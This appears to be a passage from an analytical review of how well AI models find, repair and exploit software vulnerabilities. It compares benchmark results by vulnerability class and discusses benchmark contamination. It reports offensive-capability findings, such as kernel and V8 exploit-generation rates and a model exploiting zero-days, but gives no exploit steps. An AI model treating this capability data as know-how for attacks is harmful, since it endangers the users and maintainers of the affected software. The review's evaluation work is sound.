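Different models may also find different bugs. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study by Echo, a software supply chain company. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 (an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai) on the same three open-source projects, two Java libraries and a JavaScript package, with the same search system and checks. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach. Of these issues, 100 were found by only one model each, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

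Echo concludes that a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. Echo is a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that a single scan isn't enough. It hasn't named the projects because it is still disclosing the flaws, so outsiders can't repeat the test yet.

The low overlap may also have a simpler explanation. A model doesn't search a program the same way every time, and two runs of one model can produce different findings. Suppose there were N issues and a single model had the same chance p of finding each one in a run. Over three runs, the expected numbers would be:

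found once = 3p(1 − p)²N

found twice = 3p²(1 − p)N

found three times = p³N

With N = 288 and p = 1/6, these formulas come very close to Echo's results.

| Found by | Echo's three models | Three runs of one imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| One model or run | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 1.3 |

The first two rows have to match, because N and p were chosen to fit them. Only the last row tests the idea, and it involves a single issue. But the example shows that Echo's overlap figures alone aren't enough to distinguish differences between models from variation between runs.

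The imaginary model is too simple because real bugs vary in difficulty, and repeated runs of one model would tend to find the same easy ones. Those runs would overlap more than in the example, so differences between the models would explain more of Echo's result. The three models did differ in other ways, with Mythos having the most validated findings overall and GPT-5.6 Sol leading on one project. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run each model several times and compare its findings across runs. Mitchell doesn't report how many times each model ran.

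The search cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so someone could run GLM-5.3 thirteen times for less than the price of one Mythos search. For both attackers and defenders, that would be useful if repeated runs keep finding new issues. If the models keep missing the same issues, paying for a different model would help more.

Even lasting differences wouldn't necessarily mean that the models have different class profiles. Each model could find a different third of the injection flaws and a different third of the access control flaws, and all three would then have the same recall in each class. Echo's published figures group the issues by severity, which the models rated poorly. They rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after testing. One model rated an issue in the JavaScript package critical, another rated it high and the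 third classified it as documented behaviour, while Echo's final rating was low.

### Public tallies of AI-found bugs

The public totals are much larger than the counts in any of these tests, but they include almost no information about class. The best-documented total covers Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures from 22 May 2026, which Echo compiled.

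| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixes in the projects' own code | 97 |
| Published security advisories | 88 |

The outside firms accepted 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate applies to the other 21,119 only if the reviewed ones were a fair sample. A class breakdown of the published advisories would be an even less reliable guide to the candidates, because the advisories represented only 0.4% of them at that date. Bugs with a clear crash log are easier to review and may move through review and publication faster, which would make memory errors look more common than they were among the candidates.

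Other reports group bugs by severity or give only a total. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic sent maintainers 1,129 bugs without further vetting, at their request, and that the model rated 175 of the bugs high or critical. According to a ProPublica investigation into Microsoft on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page, Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in the company's collaboration software, SharePoint, in April 2026. Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

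pancake cites one of the best-known totals, Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 for bugs that Mythos found. That number alone can't show whether the model was better at finding memory errors or flaws in the browser's permission rules. The 372 radare2 reports include CWE details, so pancake could sort them by class, but the result would largely reflect the memory checker that the scanner used.

Totals also leave out failures. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's showcased examples are representative without knowing how many false alarms the model produced before filtering. It adds that models do best on code resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source projects. Many public tallies come from that kind of code.

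### Why a count can't give recall

A count of the flaws a model found isn't enough to determine its recall, which also depends on how many flaws exist. Suppose an operating system contains 3,000 memory errors and 25 access control flaws, and a model finds 300 of the memory errors and 20 of the access control flaws. Its recall is 10% for memory errors and 80% for access control flaws, so it is weaker at finding memory errors even though it found far more of them.

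Evaluators can get a total by using bugs that people have already found and fixed, as Anthropic did with its 21 logic bugs. This measures recall only for the listed bugs. The models found 15 times as many bugs outside the list as were on it, so the list covered a small part of what was there. The listed bugs may also be unusual, because people had already found them.

The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of recall. If a fuzzer finds 40 vulnerabilities and a model, working separately, finds 10 of them, the model's recall on vulnerabilities the fuzzer can find is about 25%. The estimate will be too high if both searches favour the same easy bugs, and it doesn't cover bugs that neither can find. It is also much more useful for memory errors than for logic bugs, because fuzzers find too few logic bugs for a comparison.

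A mathematical proof can establish that some code contains no bugs of certain kinds. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 points where fuzzers feed data into the libraries. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. Within those limits, any memory error that a model reports is a false alarm, so the code is useful for measuring false positive rates. The code could still contain logic bugs that don't trigger a crash or failed assertion.

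## Do models exploit and repair the same classes that they find?

The ranking of classes by model skill changes when models have to repair flaws instead of recognising them. Code injection, one of the classes that models recognised best in Python, had the lowest repair rate in a study of ten models. Skill at exploitation is harder to compare across classes because most tests group their results by something other than class, such as difficulty.

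### Repair rates by class

*CVE-Factory* tests repair, using an automated system that turned CVE records into working copies of vulnerable software. Its test set, LiveCVEBench, has 190 vulnerabilities across 14 programming languages. The model gets the software and a complaint written like a user's bug report, and has to fix the code. One set of tests then repeats the attack, and another checks that the rest of the program still works.

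The researchers ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, in up to four agent frameworks (software that lets a model run commands and edit files). The table shows the average repair rates, along with CVE-Factory's separate figures for two models.

| Class | All ten models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system command injection | 46.6% | – | – |
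| Access control | 27.1% | 44.2% | 33.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 25.1% | – | – |
| Path traversal | 17.9% | – | – |
| Code injection | 10.8% | 30.6% | 4.2% |
| Memory safety | – | 41.0% | 32.7% |

CVE-Factory suggests that models do well when a flaw follows a familiar code pattern, and badly when fixing it requires reasoning about the whole system. The gap between command injection and access control fits this explanation. Code injection doesn't fit, because a call that runs text as code is about as easy to spot as any mistake in the table. Cross-site scripting, another form of injection, also scored slightly below access control.

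These rates are based on fewer flaws than attempts, because the same flaws were tried with different models and frameworks. Cross-site scripting, the most common class, had 850 attempts. The published results cover 28 combinations of model and framework, so those attempts probably involved only about 30 different flaws. For code injection, if Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 made equal numbers of attempts, the smallest number that gives both percentages is 72 each, with 22 successes for Opus and three for Sonnet. That would be 18 flaws, each tried in four frameworks.

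How well a model repairs flaws, both overall and by class, also depends on the framework it runs in. Running in the Terminus-2 framework, Opus 4.5 repaired 42.3% of all the flaws, but it repaired only 27.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. CVE-Factory attributes the difference to Claude Code's instructions, which didn't require the model to test its fix. The effect varied by class, with Terminus-2 stronger on memory safety and Claude Code comparatively stronger on cross-site scripting.

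Programming language seems to explain little about repair rates beyond the effect of vulnerability class. Models repaired 31.4% of flaws in JavaScript, 30.7% in PHP, 23.6% in Python and 23.4% in C. The researchers calculated what each language's rate would be if only its mix of classes mattered, and the results were within about 2.5 percentage points of the actual rates. But this check is partly circular because memory errors occur mostly in C, so their repair rate is largely a repair rate for C.

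Training can also change the rates quickly. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a small open model, on records of Opus 4.5 working through more than 1,000 other repair tasks. Its overall repair rate rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, and its successful repairs of flaws such as command injection and code injection rose by 350%. The low rate for code injection may therefore be due more to what the models had practised than to any fixed limit.

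### Why code injection might be easy to recognise but hard to repair

Sun and Meng's DREA system, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, judged five of seven code injection pairs correctly, or 71%. That is far above the 10.8% repair rate in LiveCVEBench, which is an average over ten models including DeepSeek-V3.2, but the tests were very different. Sun and Meng gave the model a single Python function to judge. In LiveCVEBench, models had to find the mistake in a whole project, which could include a separate database and web server, and write a patch that passed two sets of tests. The 71% also has a wide 95% interval, from 36% to 92%.

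The classes may not match either. When selecting flaws, CVE-Factory grouped code injection with several related weaknesses, including prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters the defaults that objects in a JavaScript program inherit. If its scores use the same grouping, "code injection" covers more kinds of mistake there than in Sun and Meng's test.

Access control showed the opposite pattern. Models recognised at most one of Sun and Meng's five access control pairs, yet repaired 27.1% of the access control flaws in LiveCVEBench. The bug report may explain part of this, because a user who complains that one customer can open another's invoices has already stated the rule that the program breaks. Working out that rule is a large part of recognising the flaw.

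A real gap between recognising and repairing code injection is also plausible. A model can recognise the flaw just by following an outsider's text to the place where the program runs it, but a repair has to stop every dangerous input while letting legitimate ones through. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a case in Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, where the program passed users' text to a component that evaluates expressions. Models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text, which may block the known attack but leave others open. A sound repair would replace the component with a restricted version.

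### Six complex flaws and a dispute about grading

Spring AI was one of six cases in a study by the password-manager company 1Password. The other five were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ and Google's Gemini CLI. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write patches for recently disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

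Each model wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for every combination of three working arrangements and nine prompts. Two arrangements let the model check and revise its patch, and the third gave it a single try. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model looked for the official patch, leaving 6,080.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
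|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt gave only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong.

Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises the main points of a critical review that Trail of Bits, a security company, published in September 2026. Trail of Bits found that the models were told in some prompts to apply the wrong fix or not to test their work, and that they ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the task, though it acknowledged that blocking one attack is much less than a full repair.

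The complaint about wrong guidance is fair, but wrong guidance explains little of the result, since the clean-fix rate is only five percentage points higher when the guidance is right. The reasoning settings and the bans on testing may have mattered more. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the models back.

The grading is a bigger weakness. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the grades. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, cites the paper's own figure that the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. With that much disagreement, the 26.0% figure is far too precise. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and wrongly claims very little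 earlier work exists on the subject.

Both sides have something at stake. 1Password used the paper to launch a research team. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme to fix open-source software, and the paper criticises two of the programme's patches. Hussain and the people who wrote the paper used to work at Trail of Bits.

Neither set of figures shows how skill varies by class. 1Password reports that clean-fix rates varied considerably between the six flaws, but six is too few to tell whether class made a difference. It also lists four of the six as "remote code execution", which is an outcome an attacker could achieve through many types of mistake.

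### When a patch stops the crash but leaves the flaw

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more careful test, found a similar gap between blocking an attack and repairing a flaw. It gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ projects. Each agent got the source code, an input that crashed the program and the memory checker's report of the crash. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code to keep agents from reproducing patches from their training data.

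They then generated other inputs that triggered the same flaw and checked whether these still caused errors after each patch. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests, and compared the patched program's behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. The table gives the results for four of the agents.

| Agent and model | Original crash stops | Related crashes also stop | Normal behaviour preserved | Passes everything |
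|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

GPT-5 stopped the original crash much more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer correct repairs. Across all 11 agents, counting every stopped crash as a repair inflated the repair rate by a factor of 1.83. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent. Increasing the budget from $5 to $25 per task raised the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

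One example, from an earlier test set called SEC-bench, involves mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a long series of arguments into a list. Code that required a list then treated one of the arguments as a memory address and read from the wrong place. The developers fixed the compiler, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped that crash, but other operations could still cause the same bad read. Some inputs could also pass the check and silently produce wrong results. For those inputs, the patch turned a memory error into a logic bug that no memory checker would detect.

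Memory checkers help less with repair than with search, because a crash is good evidence of a bug, but a patch can stop the crash without fixing the bug. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 only added a safeguard near where the program had crashed.

PatchBench is harder than ordinary repair work because it includes only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. On SEC-bench, which has no such rule and checks only the original crash, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks. PatchBench's tasks cover 16 types of weakness, but Shen and colleagues report no scores by type, so their results don't show whether some memory errors are easier to repair than others.

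AI agents are getting better at repairing vulnerabilities, at least on a fixed set of them. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports results on 63 vulnerabilities from AIxCC, a US government contest for automated security systems. A 2025 agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 33 of them correctly, or 52%. By early 2026 the best agents repaired about 45, or 71%.

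### The few exploitation scores with classes

An advantage of exploitation tests over search tests is that evaluators can grade them by whether the model achieved the attacker's goal. For example, an evaluator can hide a secret on a machine and check whether the model retrieved it, whatever kind of flaw it used. Such tests could in principle cover access control and logic bugs as easily as memory errors.

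One study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), reports exploitation results by class. Its agents competed in contests where each side attacked the other's machines and defended its own. The researchers then read the agents' logs, labelled the flaws by hand and counted how often an attack got into the machine.

| Class | Successful attempts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 8 of 16 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
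| Input validation | 12 of 30 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Credentials | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| File upload | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2% to 47% |
| SQL injection | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 49% |

Models were best at exploiting command injection, which also ranked first in repair. They were worst at exploiting SQL injection, although they recognised it better than any other class in a JavaScript test. But the researchers warn against reading much into either result. All five intervals overlap, and the SQL injection figure comes from two attempts on each of two machines, so it could be low only because those machines were unusually hard.

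*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger and groups its results by type of crash. The model gets a description of a past vulnerability and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. Causing a crash is only the first step towards a useful exploit. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 18% of all tasks, and on 10% to 25% of the tasks for each of the ten most common crash types.

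That narrow range is weak evidence that a flaw's class makes little difference. A crash type records a symptom, and as the mruby example shows, an out-of-bounds read can begin with a mistake in a compiler. The test also excludes flaws that don't crash the program, so it can't compare memory errors with access control flaws. Sonnet 4 is old, and newer models score so high on CyberGym that the test can hardly distinguish them.

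### FrontierCyber

The security company Irregular has a harder test, FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware. An evaluator sets a checkable goal, such as running code on a server, but doesn't plant a flaw or prescribe a route. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

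| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular publishes these results by difficulty and gives no scores by vulnerability class. The difficulty ratings are predictions, and below the Elite level they matched the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Something other than predicted difficulty must have affected which challenges the models could solve. It could be the type of flaw, but the type of target or the tools available could matter just as much.

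Irregular describes three of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited. Two were memory errors, one in a widely used database system and one in a browser's JavaScript engine. The third was an access control flaw on a mobile phone that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. So the model has exploited at least one access control flaw without being told about it, but three chosen examples can't show how often it succeeds with either kind of flaw.

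The test also combines search and exploitation. When a model fails a challenge, the score doesn't show whether it missed the flaw or found it and couldn't exploit it. Irregular's smaller tests, called Atomic Challenges, measure some skills separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion. The large gain on FrontierCyber therefore didn't extend to every skill an attacker might need.

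### A clearer gain in exploitation than in discovery

Models can also improve at exploitation faster than at discovery. Carlini and colleagues reported a sharp jump in exploitation from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence for that jump.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

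Epoch AI found no test of finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used CVE records from 21 organisations instead. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities in those records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, so the organisations may have searched much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

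Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program that AI scanners had already examined, and raised four false alarms. This single case suggests a modest gain over earlier tools, though any model would find little in a program with few flaws left.

Epoch AI had good tests of exploitation but only indirect evidence about discovery, so it could have missed an equally large gain in discovery. It thinks Mythos Preview is better at discovery mainly because the model raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real.

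The index doesn't separate vulnerability classes, and some of its tests favour certain ones. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 past vulnerabilities from Chrome's V8 engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. A model succeeds only if it uses the vulnerability to run code of its choosing. This favours memory errors, which can often give an attacker that control. A flaw in an invoice page that shows customers each other's bills wouldn't count, however serious the leak, because the attacker runs no code.

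Mythos Preview's gain extends beyond tests of that kind. Epoch AI also cites Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and their flaws are usually mistakes in the rules about who may move money. Success is measured by the amount stolen in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited every contract it was tested on, so it can exploit some logic and access control flaws. Because it never failed, the results don't show which of those flaws are hardest for it.

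## How much do published CVEs inflate the scores?

Most of the tests described so far use flaws that were already published. A model's training data may include these test cases or descriptions of them, which is called contamination, so a good score can reflect memory as well as skill. Published results differ on how much contamination matters, and some models even score higher on flaws that appeared after their training data ended.

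### Five things that can leak

If the badge printer's missing length check gets a CVE, several kinds of material about it may appear on the public web, and each could help a model with a different task.

| What leaks | What it could tell a model | Scores it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory | Version 2 doesn't check the length of names | Recognition, search and naming the class |
| The patch | The exact lines that the developer added | Repair and paired tests |
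| The proof of concept | A name that crashes the printer | Exploitation |
| The test suite | The test's own cases and answers | Any |
| Near-copies of the code | The same function in another program, already labelled as flawed | Recognition |

A model that has memorized the patch has an advantage in a paired test because it can label the patched version safe without identifying what was wrong with the vulnerable one. In a repair test, the benefit depends on the scoring. If graders compare the model's patch with the official one, a partly memorized copy can earn credit. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, reports that measured ability fell when researchers checked the result with a working exploit instead of comparing text.

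Public test suites inflate scores most directly. Korda and Evron cite research on software engineering tests in which models, in the worst case, passed leaked cases 4.9 times as often as other cases. They also cite a study that found 17% to 99% of the samples in common vulnerability datasets were duplicates. Ordinary coding tests have the same problem. Kadam (2026) recounts in *Beyond Passing Tests* that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known bug-fixing test, in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated".

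A model with web access can also look up the answer during the test. This inflates scores as contamination does, except that the answer comes from the web rather than the training data. Evaluators can prevent this inflation by turning off web search or, as 1Password did, by discarding attempts in which the model looked up the answer.

### What a proof of concept is worth

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a model to have a proof of concept. Its test, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core of each operating system. The agent has to turn a known flaw into a specific ability, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory. It always gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and in half of the runs it also gets a proof of concept.

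The table combines the results of 11 pairings of an agent framework with a model.

| Tasks | Without a proof of concept | With a proof of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 34 of 275 (12%) | 80 of 275 (29%) |
| Windows | 3 of 220 (1%) | 33 of 220 (15%) |
| Both | 37 of 495 (7.5%) | 113 of 495 (22.8%) |

Giving agents the proof of concept tripled their success rate, but they still failed more than three-quarters of the time. The best pairing, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 15 of the 45 tasks without it and 31 with it.

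A proof of concept that a model remembers from training would probably help it less than one in the prompt. But the models may have remembered some of these exploits even in the runs where the prompt had no proof of concept, which would make the measured benefit of including one too small.

KEX-bench also limits how much a leaked exploit can help. The target address or value changes on every run, so an agent can't succeed by repeating an old exploit unchanged. Jang and colleagues replayed old exploits six times, and the checker rejected all six. A leaked exploit could help more on a test with a fixed target.

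### OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench

The largest reported drop in score is on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on both versions.

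| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| Version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

The 5.5% understates Sol's ability. OpenAI attributes the low score to the test's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% has no matching adjustment, so comparing it with 11.5% may not be completely fair either.

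A simple model shows how much contamination it would take to explain these drops. Suppose a model remembers a share *m* of the old cases and always succeeds on them, and succeeds on the rest at the rate *s* that it achieved on the new cases:

score on the old test = m + (1 − m) × s

With *s* = 0.115, Sol's score of 0.785 requires *m* = 0.76. Astra's score of 1 requires *m* = 1, which means it would have had to remember a usable exploit for every case. That is hard to believe, because agents in KEX-bench often failed even when given a proof of concept, though Astra is much stronger than the models tested there.

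The new cases are therefore probably harder as well. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not let an attacker run code under the test's conditions, in which case no model could score 100%. Astra's score of 39.0% corresponds to 7.8 vulnerabilities out of 20, so it must be an average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. If each attempt was scored as pass or fail, Astra must have exploited at least eight of the vulnerabilities at least once. If those eight are the only exploitable ones, the highest possible score is 40%, and Astra nearly reached it.

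The two tests may also have different criteria for success. The new version requires the model to run code of its choosing. Jang and colleagues describe the original as a series of steps that starts with reaching the flawed code and crashing the program, and ends with running code. If Sol's 78.5% includes credit for the earlier steps, part of its drop comes from the difference in scoring. Fuzzers and AI agents may also have already removed the easier bugs from V8 by the summer of 2026, leaving harder ones to be disclosed.

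Astra's remaining score can't all come from memory, because it found and used two zero-days while working on the new cases. It also did well on SRE-Bench, a second test that OpenAI chose because of the same concern. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

The older test, ExploitBench, hid much of the difference between the two models. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on that test and 3.4 times Sol's adjusted score on the newer cases. Both tests use only V8, so we can't infer anything from the drop about injection or access control in web applications.

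### Code from the same project

Leaks can also occur within a dataset when researchers train a detector on one part and test it on another. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) contains 30,637 Java methods (functions) from 1,740 CVEs and more than 700 projects. The researchers trained four small models on part of the collection and tested them on the rest, splitting it in several ways. The table gives the F1 scores.

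| Model | Random division | New projects | Newer CVEs | New weakness families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | – |
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |

A random division puts methods from the same project in both parts, so a model can learn a project's coding patterns instead of the signs of a flaw. All four models did worse on projects they hadn't seen, by 42, 28, 15 and 9 points out of 100, in the order of the table. Szolnoki and Antal say this reproduces an earlier finding for C and C++, where the drop was 15 to 40 points, but only one of their four drops is clearly inside that range. CodeBERT's score of zero exaggerates its failure. It called every method safe at the standard threshold, but its confidence scores still ranked flawed methods about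 as well as the other models' did.

Near-copies don't seem to be the main cause. Filtering out methods that were at least 80% similar left the random split effectively unchanged. Either the filter missed many copies or the models relied on looser similarities, such as a project's function names.

The last column is the most relevant to class profiles. For that test, the researchers withheld whole families of weaknesses from training, such as all cross-site scripting. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT lost more than half of their F1, and UniXcoder lost about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ between columns, but it suggests that a trained detector's score on a class depends heavily on whether its training data included that class. Large general models learn from far more varied material, and their scores may depend less on whether a given class was included.

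### Comparing flaws from before and after the cutoff

Evaluators usually can't inspect a large model's training data, so they test for contamination using its knowledge cutoff, the date when that data is said to end. If contamination raises scores, the model should do better on CVEs published before the cutoff than on later ones.

Szolnoki and Antal tried this with eight models they hadn't trained. They gave each one 200 methods from CVEs published since July 2023, then calculated F1 for the whole sample and for the part after the model's cutoff. The table covers the four models they call the strongest. Its third column refers to the full test set of 12,139 methods, from which they drew the sample.

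| Model | Cutoff | Methods from before the cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, after the cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Three of the four stronger models did slightly better on the flaws they couldn't have read about. The paper says all four did, but its figures show that DeepSeek-V3 did worse. Of the four weaker models, three did better and one did the same. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older CVEs were harder. If so, contamination could still have raised the scores on them, and the extra difficulty could have hidden the effect.

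The comparison is also too weak to detect a modest effect. It measures the later flaws against the whole sample, which includes them, instead of against the earlier flaws. It also uses little data. If the sample has the same share of vulnerable methods as the full collection, about 17%, Claude Sonnet 4's post-cutoff score is based on about 82 methods, 14 of them vulnerable. Missing one more of those 14 would lower its F1 by about 0.04, as much as the reported gain.

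#### Different results at different stages of an attack

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares tasks involving CVEs published before a model's cutoff with all other tasks. The tasks are staged attacks on 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems, which contain 208 flaws with CVEs and 83 without. The nine models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are all far behind current ones.

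The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the nine models.

| Stage | CVEs from before the cutoff | Later CVEs and flaws without a CVE | Models that did better on the earlier CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Removing those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing which to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing a working exploit | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
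| Correcting a faulty exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had only a limited effect, because the earlier CVEs gave models no consistent advantage across the stages. But within some stages the difference was consistent, with every model better at listing the earlier CVEs and worse at writing exploits for them.

Both patterns may be due more to the kinds of flaw than to memory. The second group includes weak passwords and faulty settings, which have no CVE record. The models wrote web searches to list weaknesses, and a flaw is easier to find by searching if it has an official record in a standard format. The advantage could therefore come from what was on the web during the test rather than from the training data.

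Exploiting a published CVE can be more complicated than using a weak password, which may take a single login attempt. One CVE exploit required 12 parameters, and GPT-4o supplied only four.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The average score for choosing the next attack is 0.25 over all tasks but higher in both groups. Dividing the tasks must have changed how the score works, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain even if their directions are right.

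Yang and colleagues built customised systems and didn't publish the tasks or answers before testing the models, so a model couldn't have read about the test itself. It could still have read about a CVE in one of the systems.

#### Higher scores after the cutoff

When models decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, their scores can also rise after the cutoff. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. In their November 2026 review, Ullah and colleagues say the result contradicts a simple memorisation explanation and points to differences between older and newer records.

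One such difference could be how complete the CVE records are. In Dixit and colleagues' data, records from 2024 were more often complete than those from 2022. A fuller description may help a model judge a flaw better, whether or not it has seen the flaw before. This is only a possible explanation, and it wouldn't apply to a test in which the model sees code but no description.

Ullah and colleagues warn against randomly splitting cases from a single period, because this can't separate memory from reasoning. They recommend testing on records later than those used for training and always reporting the cutoff. This removes the doubt about memory, but flaws published in different years also differ in other ways that could affect the scores.

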